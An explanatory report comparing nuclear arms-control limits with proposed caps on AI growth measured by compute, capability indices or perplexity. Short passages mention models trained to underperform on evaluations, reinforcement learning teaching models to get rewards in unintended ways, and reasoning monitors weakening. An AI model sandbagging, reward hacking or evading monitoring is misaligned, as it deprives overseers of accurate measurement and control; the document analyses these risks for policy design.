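The first limit on nuclear testing, in August 1963, covered tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections, according to a government history held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). Underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. The Soviet Union had offered two or three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. After the signing, the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and said seismic instruments were enough.

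After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, testing moved underground, where the United States conducted more than 800 of its 1,030 nuclear tests, the last in 1992. The treaty ended most radioactive fallout, but it slowed weapons development only by making tests more expensive and restricting their size.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit took effect 21 months later, in March 1976, and the United States conducted a series of very large tests toward the end of that interval. The limit mattered less than it seems because missiles were becoming more accurate. Against a hardened target such as a silo, halving a warhead's miss distance is as effective as multiplying its explosive power by eight.

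The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It cannot enter into force until 44 listed countries have ratified it, and as of 2025 nine of them, including the United States, Russia and China, had either not ratified it or withdrawn their ratification. Governments have mostly respected the ban even though it does not bind them. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and from then until 2025 only North Korea announced further tests.

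A complete halt to testing limits development more than a quota does, though there are still substitutes for tests. American laboratories now rely on computer simulation and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. They have refurbished existing warheads and have not fielded a completely new design since testing ended. But simulations depend on data from past tests, and the United States had 1,030 tests to draw on when India, which refused to sign the ban, had carried out one. The ban therefore slows a newcomer much more than an established nuclear power.

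### The parallel cutbacks of 1964

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and governments have tried to limit the production of both. On 20 April 1964 President Johnson announced a further reduction in uranium enrichment over four years. Together with earlier cuts, it would lower American plutonium production by 20 percent and enriched uranium production by 40 percent, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made a simultaneous announcement in Moscow.

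Khrushchev described the arrangement, which involved no treaty, as "parallel actions" in *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*. He promised to stop building two large new plutonium projects but said he could not yet give a figure for uranium. The United States had committed to percentage reductions, but the Soviet Union had promised only an unspecified reduction for uranium, so even perfect inspections could not have shown whether it had kept that promise.

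Johnson had wanted to go further. In remarks earlier that year, also published by the American Presidency Project, he offered to close more factories if the Soviet Union did the same "plant by plant, with inspection on both sides". An early draft of a message to Khrushchev proposed inspecting some of the closed facilities, according to a source note in the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament* records. Confirming that a plant has closed is much easier than confirming that a running plant has cut its output.

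The United States cut production further than it had promised. It stopped enriching uranium for weapons in 1964 and shut most of its plutonium reactors by the early 1970s. But it gave up little by doing so. It had enough material for its arsenal to keep growing until 1967, and Johnson spoke of cutting back "unneeded nuclear materials" in remarks published by the American Presidency Project. The Soviet Union had far less material and kept producing more. Its arsenal grew from roughly 5,000 warheads in 1964 to about 40,000 in 1986.

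### Pakistan and the fissile material cutoff

A *fissile material cutoff* would end all production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Eisenhower was the first American president to propose one, as a first step while a ban on the bomb was not technically feasible. *We can't go on the way we are* (National Security Archive, 2010) traces the failed attempts since. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, agreed in 1995 to negotiate a treaty, but negotiations had not started thirty years later. The United States, Russia, Britain and France say they have stopped production. They give up little by stopping, because they made far more material during the Cold War than they now need.

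Pakistan has blocked the negotiations since 2009, arguing that a treaty banning only future production would lock in India's advantage. India had roughly 180 warheads in 2025 and Pakistan roughly 170, so Pakistan's argument concerns material that India has not yet turned into weapons. India has several tonnes of plutonium that was separated from power-reactor fuel and is not under international inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN nuclear watchdog, assumes that 8 kilograms is enough for a bomb, so each tonne could supply 125 bombs. India says the plutonium is for reactors.

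Pakistan also points to a 2008 decision by the main nuclear suppliers to let India import uranium for its civilian reactors. The imports allow India to save its own limited supply for weapons. Pakistan therefore wants a treaty that covers existing stocks as well as new production.

The usual reply is that Pakistan would be worse off without a treaty. India has a much larger economy and more reactors, so it should pull further ahead in an unlimited competition. Kato Tomosaburo made the same argument in 1921 for accepting a Japanese fleet 60 percent the size of America's. The argument is less convincing for Pakistan, which has kept pace with India for two decades without a cutoff and built four plutonium reactors at Khushab. But critics who think Pakistan is delaying a treaty to build up its own stock can also point to those reactors.

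Supporters of the treaty add that deterrence requires enough weapons to survive an attack, and that a country with 170 weapons does not need to match its rival's stock of fissile material. They also note that the 1995 mandate lets any government raise the question of existing stocks during the talks. Pakistan answers that the countries with large stocks will refuse once negotiations have begun, which seems a fair prediction. India could narrow the dispute by placing its reactor plutonium under inspection. That would remove much of the potential growth that worries Pakistan without requiring either country to give up a weapon.

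### How the Iran agreement lengthened breakout

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers limited Iran's capacity to make bomb material. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 moves outwards.

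Most of the effort in enriching uranium comes at the start. A plant has to process at least 141 kilograms of natural uranium to obtain one kilogram of uranium-235. At 3.67 percent enrichment, 27 kilograms of uranium contain that same kilogram, and at 60 percent, less than two kilograms do. Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent therefore takes nearly three quarters of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, and enriching it to 60 percent takes about 98 percent.

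The *breakout time*, here the time needed to make enough material for one bomb, is roughly the remaining enrichment work divided by the work the centrifuges do each year. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. The table's estimates are based on an assumed 0.9 units a year for each of Iran's basic IR-1 centrifuges and exclude losses and the time needed to rearrange the machines.

| IR-1 centrifuges running | Enriched uranium in stock | Work remaining (units) | Breakout time |
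|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Over 840 kg at 3.67% | 1,460 | 2 months |
| 5,060 | Over 840 kg at 3.67% | 1,460 | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 203 kg at 3.67% | 4,400 | 6 months |
| 5,060 | 203 kg at 3.67% | 4,400 | 12 months |
| 5,060 | 43 kg at 60% | 90 | 1 week |

The top row resembles Iran's position before the agreement, when it was running about 10,000 centrifuges and had several tonnes of enriched uranium. The fourth row shows the limits it accepted. Halving the number of centrifuges doubled the breakout time and removing most of the uranium tripled it, so together they lengthened it sixfold. This matches the American government's estimates at the time, which gave a breakout time of two to three months before the agreement and at least a year under it.

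The agreement limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges for ten years. It also capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and the stock at 300 kilograms of uranium gas (203 kilograms of uranium) for fifteen years. The cap on enrichment was necessary because a small stock at 60 percent would have made the other limits ineffective, as the last row of the table shows.

Iran could also have gotten around a limit on the number of centrifuges by building better ones, as the superpowers had done with warheads. Its newer IR-6 enriches uranium several times as fast as an IR-1. The negotiators therefore restricted the pace of research. Iran could test only small numbers of advanced centrifuges and could not accumulate enriched uranium from them. From the end of the eighth year, it could make up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced types, but without the rotors they need to work.

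These restrictions were due to end in stages. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that, with advanced centrifuges, the breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about thirteen years. Opponents considered this the agreement's main flaw. Supporters answered that the breakout time was already only two or three months without an agreement, and that some inspections would continue after the limits ended.

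### After the American withdrawal

Iran put the limits into effect in January 2016, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying with the main ones. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and restored sanctions, objecting among other things to the limits' expiry dates. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the caps on its enriched uranium stockpile and enrichment level. It began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April, and it installed thousands of advanced centrifuges.

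The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent by 13 June 2025 (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). That is enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the same day, and the United States joined in. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. The UN sanctions that the agreement had suspended returned later that year.

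A second war began on 28 February 2026 (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In June, the United States and Iran reached an interim deal under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). The deal left the rest of the nuclear programme to two months of further talks (Arab News, *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program*, 2026). Negotiators had reportedly considered halting enrichment for 15 to 20 years (Latin Times, *U.S. and Iran Reportedly Weigh Memorandum That Would Freeze Enrichment*, 2026), which is longer than any building holiday the naval powers tried.

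The talks had stalled by September, when the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran's ambassador said that the strikes had made safe access to the sites impossible, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's president offered to accept verification as part of a wider deal. In October, ANI (2026) reported on a draft that proposed sending the highly enriched uranium to a third country as one option. In November, Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), citing the broadcaster Al Arabiya, described a Qatari and Pakistani plan to restore the 3.67 percent limit.

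In November, inspectors did not know the baseline for such a limit. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began, and still did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material. Outsiders could no longer measure Iran's stock of enriched uranium or its centrifuges, which together determine breakout time.

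### Which limits governments kept

| Limit | Formal period | How long the parties kept it | Ease of checking | Position of the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new ICBM silos | 1972–77 | At least until 1986 | Easy | More Soviet launchers, more American warheads |
| One new type of ICBM | Signed 1979, never ratified | Until 1986, with one disputed missile | Hard | Equal limits |
| No tests except underground | Since 1963 | Still observed in 2025 | Easy | Equal limits |
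| Less bomb material | Announced in 1964, no treaty | United States kept it; Soviet promise too vague to judge | Hard | Larger American stock |
| Iran's enrichment capacity | From 2016, for 10 to 15 years | United States until 2018, Iran until 2019 | Easy, with inspectors | Limits on Iran only |

The limits that were easy to count generally lasted longer and produced fewer disputes. The agreement with Iran is the exception. Inspectors knew more about Iran's enrichment plants than satellites could reveal about Soviet missiles, but the agreement collapsed within four years because the United States changed its policy. Inspections can show that a party is complying, but they did not keep the United States from leaving.

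SALT I's short term probably made it easier to sign. A summary published by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) calls it a "holding action" to provide time for further talks. But the short term does not explain why the freeze lasted, since both governments kept to it for years after the agreement expired. The 1963 test ban has no end date and has lasted longest of all.

Equality mattered more for reaching agreements than for keeping them. The 1977 package and the fissile material cutoff both drew the complaint that one side would stop while ahead. SALT I avoided that complaint because each side led in some respect. Even so, the US Senate objected to the larger Soviet launcher numbers and asked in 1972 that any future treaty set equal levels.

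What each state had to give up fits the record better than any of these explanations. The United States had no new silos planned in 1972, and both superpowers could still put more warheads on each missile. They could also keep testing underground after 1963. Iran had no comparable freedom, because its agreement limited centrifuges, enriched uranium and research together. In exchange, it received sanctions relief that the United States could withdraw with a single decision. The agreement slowed Iran's nuclear program more effectively than SALT I slowed the superpowers' buildup, but Iran had much less reason to comply once the sanctions relief ended.

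## What an AI growth limit would measure

The naval powers measured warships in tons but still argued over whether to count fuel. Most navies soon ordered cruisers of exactly the permitted size. AI has no equally obvious unit, and developers would likewise adapt to whichever one an agreement used.

### Compute per training run

Before a training run begins, a developer can estimate its compute from the number of chips, their speed and the run's planned length. A limit on compute can therefore prevent a model from being built, whereas a limit on test scores applies only after a developer has built the model.

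Deciding which operations to count is difficult because developers train models in stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks such as coding problems, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Pretraining used to take nearly all the compute. By 2025, according to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, reinforcement learning took almost as much compute as pretraining for Grok 4 and possibly for OpenAI's GPT-5. If the two stages used equal compute, about half of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP went into reinforcement learning, and a limit on pretraining alone would not have counted that half.

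This catching up can happen only once. The compute used for reinforcement learning can grow faster than a lab's total compute while it is a small part of the total, but not after it has reached half. The same post estimates that, if this source of acceleration ends soon, it will have brought the longer trend forward by less than a year.

Developers also spend compute on running finished models, which a limit on training runs would not restrict. A model can work longer on each question, or a lab can run thousands of copies as agents. The line between use and training is also easy to blur. Suppose a finished model writes a million solved problems and the developer trains its next model on them. The developer would want to count the compute spent writing them as use, even though the problems are a large part of what the new model learned from.

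A limit on the compute used in each training run would give developers a reason to split runs. A lab could stop just below the limit, release the model, and resume training it as a new project. Drafters could prevent this by counting all the compute that ever went into a model, including its predecessors. This count would still leave out the many small experiments in which labs find better training methods.

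### Total computing capacity

A limit on a developer's total computing capacity would cover training, experiments and agents, because they all run on the same kinds of chip. Inspectors can also, in principle, count chips.

The limit would have to apply to operations per second rather than the number of chips, or developers would get around it by replacing old chips with faster ones. It would also have to specify the number format. Many AI chips do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a rule that didn't specify the format could leave a twofold loophole.

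The larger problem is that a capacity limit does not control how labs use their chips. If a lab's biggest training run uses 10 percent of its capacity, the lab can make the next run five times as large by giving it half, without buying anything. It might even cut off customers to protect its research, the opposite of the agreement's purpose. A capacity limit would therefore work much better if outsiders knew how developers divided their compute. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from the AI company Anthropic, proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee the AI agents.

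### Compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms are the most natural way around any limit on compute. Suppose an agreement lets training compute grow by 1.5× a year while algorithmic efficiency doubles each year. After three years, developers who kept to the agreement could be using 3.4 times as much compute, but their models would be as good as if they had used 27 times as much with the original methods.

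Labs under a compute limit could still improve their algorithms, much as navies put better engines into battleships they could not replace, but a new algorithm can spread through a company in a day. The limit would also give labs a stronger reason to move staff into efficiency research. If AI agents do much of that research, efficiency may improve faster than it has in the past.

Drafters could instead limit *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If efficiency doubled every year, a developer limited to 1.5× annual growth in effective compute would have to cut its physical compute by a quarter every year. This limit is much stricter than it sounds, and a government that signed it might not realize this until the algorithms had improved.

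To measure the gain, an evaluator would estimate how much compute an old, fixed training method would have needed to match the new model's accuracy at predicting text. The usual measure of that accuracy is *loss*, the average penalty for poor predictions, and small errors in loss cause large errors in the compute estimate. For example, if loss is proportional to 1/*C*^0.05, where *C* is compute, a model with 1 percent lower loss counts as having used 22 percent more compute. Effective compute is partly a measure of loss in different units, so it has the same weaknesses.

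Developers could also discover better methods without using them. In a comment on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman objects to limits on finished models because labs would keep accumulating algorithmic progress, and a rival that stole it would probably end the slowdown at once. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute, which would restrict research as well as the final training run. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI capabilities, argues instead, in a post quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), that perplexity is better than compute alone because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration. Both points are sound, since a compute cap slows the search for better algorithms but does not reflect the ones labs find, while a perplexity limit reflects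 them only when labs use them in pretraining.

### Scores on a capability index

A test of what models can do would avoid this accounting, but a single test quickly becomes less useful as models near its top score. Understanding AI, a newsletter, traces scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't memorized the answer key can hardly score above 93 percent. A limit written in MMLU points would now measure almost no further improvement.

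The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. In its standard form, a model of ability θ has an expected score of 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))) on a test of difficulty *b*, where *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI can add harder tests as models approach the maximum score on old ones.

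An index measures progress from any source. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, which makes it less likely that the acceleration is an artifact of one index.

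The scale is a weak basis for a treaty. Its zero point is arbitrary, so "10 percent growth a year" has no meaning and a limit would have to be in points. Nobody can say that going from 130 to 140 is as much progress as going from 140 to 150. Estimates of the current pace also differ. One Epoch AI estimate is that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and another is 16.6, so a limit of 15 points a year might or might not require a slowdown.

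A lab's pace can also differ from the industry's. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration was really OpenAI's and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025, with each company roughly doubling its speed once. If so, a limit on each company's annual gain would have restricted OpenAI for more than a year before it restricted Anthropic, and might then have stopped Anthropic from catching up.

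Developers under an index limit would have an incentive to score badly on the tests. They could train a model to underperform, or give evaluators a version that answers quickly without much reasoning. Even if developers do neither, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Private tests are harder to prepare for but also harder for outsiders to use. Anthropic's internal version of the index relies mostly on its own tests, and its scores are not comparable with the public ones.

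### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by text it has not seen. Models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in a test text, the evaluator looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

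*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

*L* is the average cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^*L*. If a text has three tokens and a model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, then *L* is 0.77 and the perplexity is 2.15. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each time among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

The score depends on confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate model does not always score better. Suppose one model answers every yes-or-no question correctly, but with only 60 percent confidence. Its log-perplexity is 0.51. A second model answers nine out of ten questions correctly with 95 percent confidence, and gives the right answer to the tenth a 20 percent chance. Its log-perplexity is lower, and therefore better, at 0.21, although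 it makes more mistakes.

### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict or compress a very large body of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a good predictor needs to store only what it did not predict. A log-perplexity of 0.8 corresponds to about 1.15 bits per token.

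Pachocki argues for using pretraining loss in a limit because it measures the result of pretraining, regardless of how the developer achieved it. A compute limit would miss an improvement that automated researchers found overnight, but the loss would reflect it as soon as a developer used it in pretraining.

Pachocki published scores for 13 OpenAI models, tested on the same code, which OpenAI had kept out of training. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. The table converts some values into other terms. The GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 scores come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

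| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| Newest models | Under 0.80 | Under 2.23 | Over 45% |
| Pachocki's range | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. The range is extrapolated from the abilities that appeared as earlier scores fell. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. This is a serious weakness if the range is meant to mark a danger point, but less serious if it only marks where developers should pause and assess.

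Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that none of them would exceed until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This would be a *gated limit*, a ceiling that rises only when a stated safety condition has been met. Perplexity would be one of several measures used to set the ceiling. One possible milestone for raising it is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects these monitors and other current checks to get worse as models improve. Pachocki did not name a first level or a starting date for the limit.

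### The acceleration of 2026

METR's analysis suggests that developers could reach such a limit soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

A moving limit might, for example, let log-perplexity fall by at most 0.05 a year. On OpenAI's trend, this would have restricted nobody before February 2026, because progress was less than half as fast as the limit allowed. It would now require progress to slow to a third of its recent pace. A developer starting from 0.80 would take two years to reach 0.70 under the limit, compared with about eight months at the recent pace.

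The example also shows why the wording of a limit matters, since models arrive in steps. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, about eighteen months later, was 0.057 a year. That would have broken a rule that compared individual releases, but not one based on the long-run trend.

METR cautions that the acceleration could be anywhere from fourfold to tenfold depending on how one fits the lines, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR also cautions that neither Epoch AI's index nor its own shows a break at the same time. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens to work through a problem, so test scores can rise while loss stays flat. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear because the loss had already been falling steadily.

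In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The data fit this well. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began improving again with GPT-5.3. If gw is right, the pace of 0.156 a year reflects a burst of catching up and may soon slow, and a limit set at half that pace might not restrict anyone.

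The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the curve's shape might come from the measurement. OpenAI tested its models on code, and recent models train on more code. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against the worry about code. Across 19 models with public weights, scores on code, web text and other data rose and fell together.

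Raschka would like to see OpenAI's scores plotted against training compute. That plot would help show how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Anyone choosing between a compute limit and a perplexity limit needs to know this.

### Tokenizers, test sets and gaming

Developers split text into tokens differently, which changes a model's log-perplexity. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company's system splits the passage into 130 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 0.77. If another's splits it into 180, the figure is 0.56. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit that ignored this difference would put Anthropic's models much closer to the limit.

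OpenAI staff answered that they had not made a specific proposal and could easily adjust for this. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters does remove the problem. But each company tests on its own private code, so until they share a test set, outsiders can compare how fast two companies' scores fall but can't tell who is ahead.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur in real text, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. A real developer would be subtler, and might leave out the training data that most resembles the test set or change the format in which it presents the test. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives this kind of gaming as one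 of three arguments against a limit based only on loss.

Davidmanheim thinks perplexity would still be harder to game than most alternatives. Secret test sets covering many kinds of text would help, since a developer would have to make its model worse at nearly everything to game the measure. Ivanov's finding that different kinds of text give similar results is encouraging, but it comes from models whose developers had no reason to raise their perplexity.

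### Gains after pretraining

Kaplan's more basic objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The table shows the article's figures as oaoage reports them. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

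OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. A perplexity limit would have counted none of these gains as growth.

Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. Across the 19 open models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52 percent of the progress (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent) did not depend on lower perplexity. If this holds for the leading labs, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress.

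It would probably do less than that, because labs would move people and chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Kaplan also argues that this shift could make development more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, and the model may learn to get the reward in ways its developers did not intend. The 1972 launcher freeze had a similar flaw, since both superpowers responded by putting more warheads on the missiles they were allowed.

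OpenAI can fairly reply that Pachocki proposed perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan also wants several measures, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan says Anthropic will share data with OpenAI and others. The two companies disagree more about whether loss should be central to the limit than about what to track.

### Which changes each unit would register

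| Change by a developer | Compute per run | Total capacity | Effective compute | Capability index | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining run | Yes | If it needs more chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More reinforcement learning | If the rules count it | If it needs more chips | Poorly | Yes | Barely |
| Better pretraining methods | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More computing per answer | No | If it needs more chips | No | If the tests allow it | No |
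| More copies of an agent | No | If it needs more chips | No | No | No |

If a lab ran ten times as many agents on its own research, only a limit on capacity would restrain it, and only if the lab was short of chips. But measures of capacity and compute don't reflect better algorithms, while perplexity and the index do, without anyone having to reveal a trade secret.

A combination is therefore more promising than any one unit. An agreement could set its main limit in compute, including compute used for experiments and research agents, and use perplexity and capability scores to check whether the limit was working. If a developer's compute grew by the permitted 1.5× but its loss fell as though compute had grown fivefold, the reason would probably be better methods, and the agreement could reduce the developer's compute allowance for the next year to compensate. The developer would then have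 the same reason to hide its progress as under a perplexity limit, but a false score would gain it only some extra compute, and the compute limit would still apply.

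## How an AI growth limit could be written

After choosing a unit, drafters still have to decide how much growth to permit, what would raise the limit, and which companies it covers. Few people had worked out these details by late 2026. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained that many people wanted to pace AI development but "no one knows what that means", and warned that policymakers would adopt a flawed version if this stayed unclear.

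Some proposals would let compute or capability rise by a fixed amount each year. Others would restrict the inputs to AI research, make developers wait before using a new model to build the next one, or keep the limit fixed until developers show they can go further safely. A draft bill in the US Congress would let a regulator impose several of these kinds of limits.

### A ceiling that rises every year

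OpenAI published two ideas for limiting AI growth in 2023, without giving a rate for either. *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested limiting the growth of compute used to create new models. *Governance of superintelligence*, published a few months later, suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, with a new organization backing the agreement. The second limit would also cover gains from better algorithms, but it would require an agreed way to measure capability.

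*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, posted online in spring 2023, proposes limiting AI growth to 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, a figure that Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI had suggested. The limit would apply to every country, company and individual until 2050. The post compares it to the 2°C climate target, which governments could support while disagreeing about how to meet it. It therefore proposes no enforcement.

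Under a limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the largest permitted training run would grow by 58% a year, doubling every 18 months and growing a hundredfold in a decade. In 2023 the largest runs were growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. At that pace they would grow 100,000-fold in ten years, which would take 25 years under the limit. Epoch AI now estimates growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and ten years of growth at that rate would take 35 years under the limit.

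The ceiling starts from 10^24 FLOP in 2022:

maximum FLOP = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022))

OpenAI released GPT-4, which used an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, in March 2023. The limit would not have allowed GPT-4 until March 2029, or Grok 4 until about mid-2035, ten years after its actual release.

The starting date was deliberately early, because if the ceiling began from whatever developers had reached when they signed, anyone who wanted a looser limit could get one by dragging out the talks. A commenter on the post objected that companies without a model like GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029. The reply was that many countries had accepted the same inequality over nuclear weapons, but the commenter answered that the nuclear powers could threaten those who refused, while OpenAI could not. The commenter seems right, and the problem has grown since. The ceiling for 2026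 is about one eightieth of what Grok 4 used, so a ceiling that developers might accept today would have to start later.

The target is also stricter than a 58% limit on growth in actual compute would be, because the post's preferred measure is a form of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as growth. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, the actual compute in the largest runs would have to fall by about a fifth each year.

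### The objection about unused capacity

If the permitted size of training runs grows more slowly than the world's computing capacity, the gap between the largest permitted run and the largest possible one widens every year. AI researchers call this gap a *compute overhang*. A developer that ignores the limit, or waits for it to expire, can make a sudden jump in training scale.

Another commenter on the 0.2 target attributed the gap to AI's changing share of the world's computing, which used to be small and will eventually be large. Before and after this shift, AI compute grows about as fast as computing in general, but during it AI compute grows much faster. A ceiling that rose only as fast as hardware improved would keep AI's share small and leave the spare capacity permanently available to anyone who cheated. With no ceiling, the gap would close, but developers might rush into dangerous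 capabilities. The commenter wanted a ceiling that rose faster than hardware improved but still closed the gap slowly.

One reply was that 0.2 already does this, because under Moore's law the number of transistors on a chip doubles only every two years, while the ceiling doubles every 18 months. The commenter accepted the point, but the ceiling would gain only about 12% a year on Moore's law, so a tenfold gap would take 20 years to close. Moore's law also describes a single chip, and companies buy more chips every year. If total AI computing power keeps growing 2.5× a year, as Epoch AI's sales figures imply, the gap would widen by 58% a year and reach tenfold in five years.

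Another reply is that the gap exists, but stopping people from exploiting it may be easier than making very capable AI safe in a hurry. This is the better argument, but it assumes that the limit lasts. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls unused compute "dry tinder" that could feed a very fast jump in capability once an international agreement dissolved.

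The size of the gap also depends on how many chips companies buy during the limit. If they cannot train larger models, they may buy fewer, although customer demand could keep purchases high. Chips that serve customers bring in revenue during the limit and remain available for training afterwards. A compute ceiling is therefore safer if it also restrains chip purchases, or if it rises gradually at the end instead of expiring on a single day.

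### Restricting the inputs to research

The AI Futures Project wants to limit the resources that go into AI research. Its proposals would apply to leading American AI companies, and auditors with access to company systems would check compliance. The group suggests starting with the simplest rule, a temporary pause during which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers. The government could impose this pause with little preparation. The pause's main weaknesses are that companies could generate training data before it starts and that their staff could still look for more efficient ways to run models.

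Research could then resume under a rule that divides each company's compute. At least 70% would serve outside customers, which would keep revenue coming in, and at least 25% would go to published safety research. No more than 5% could go to making models more capable, including training, experiments and AI agents working on research.

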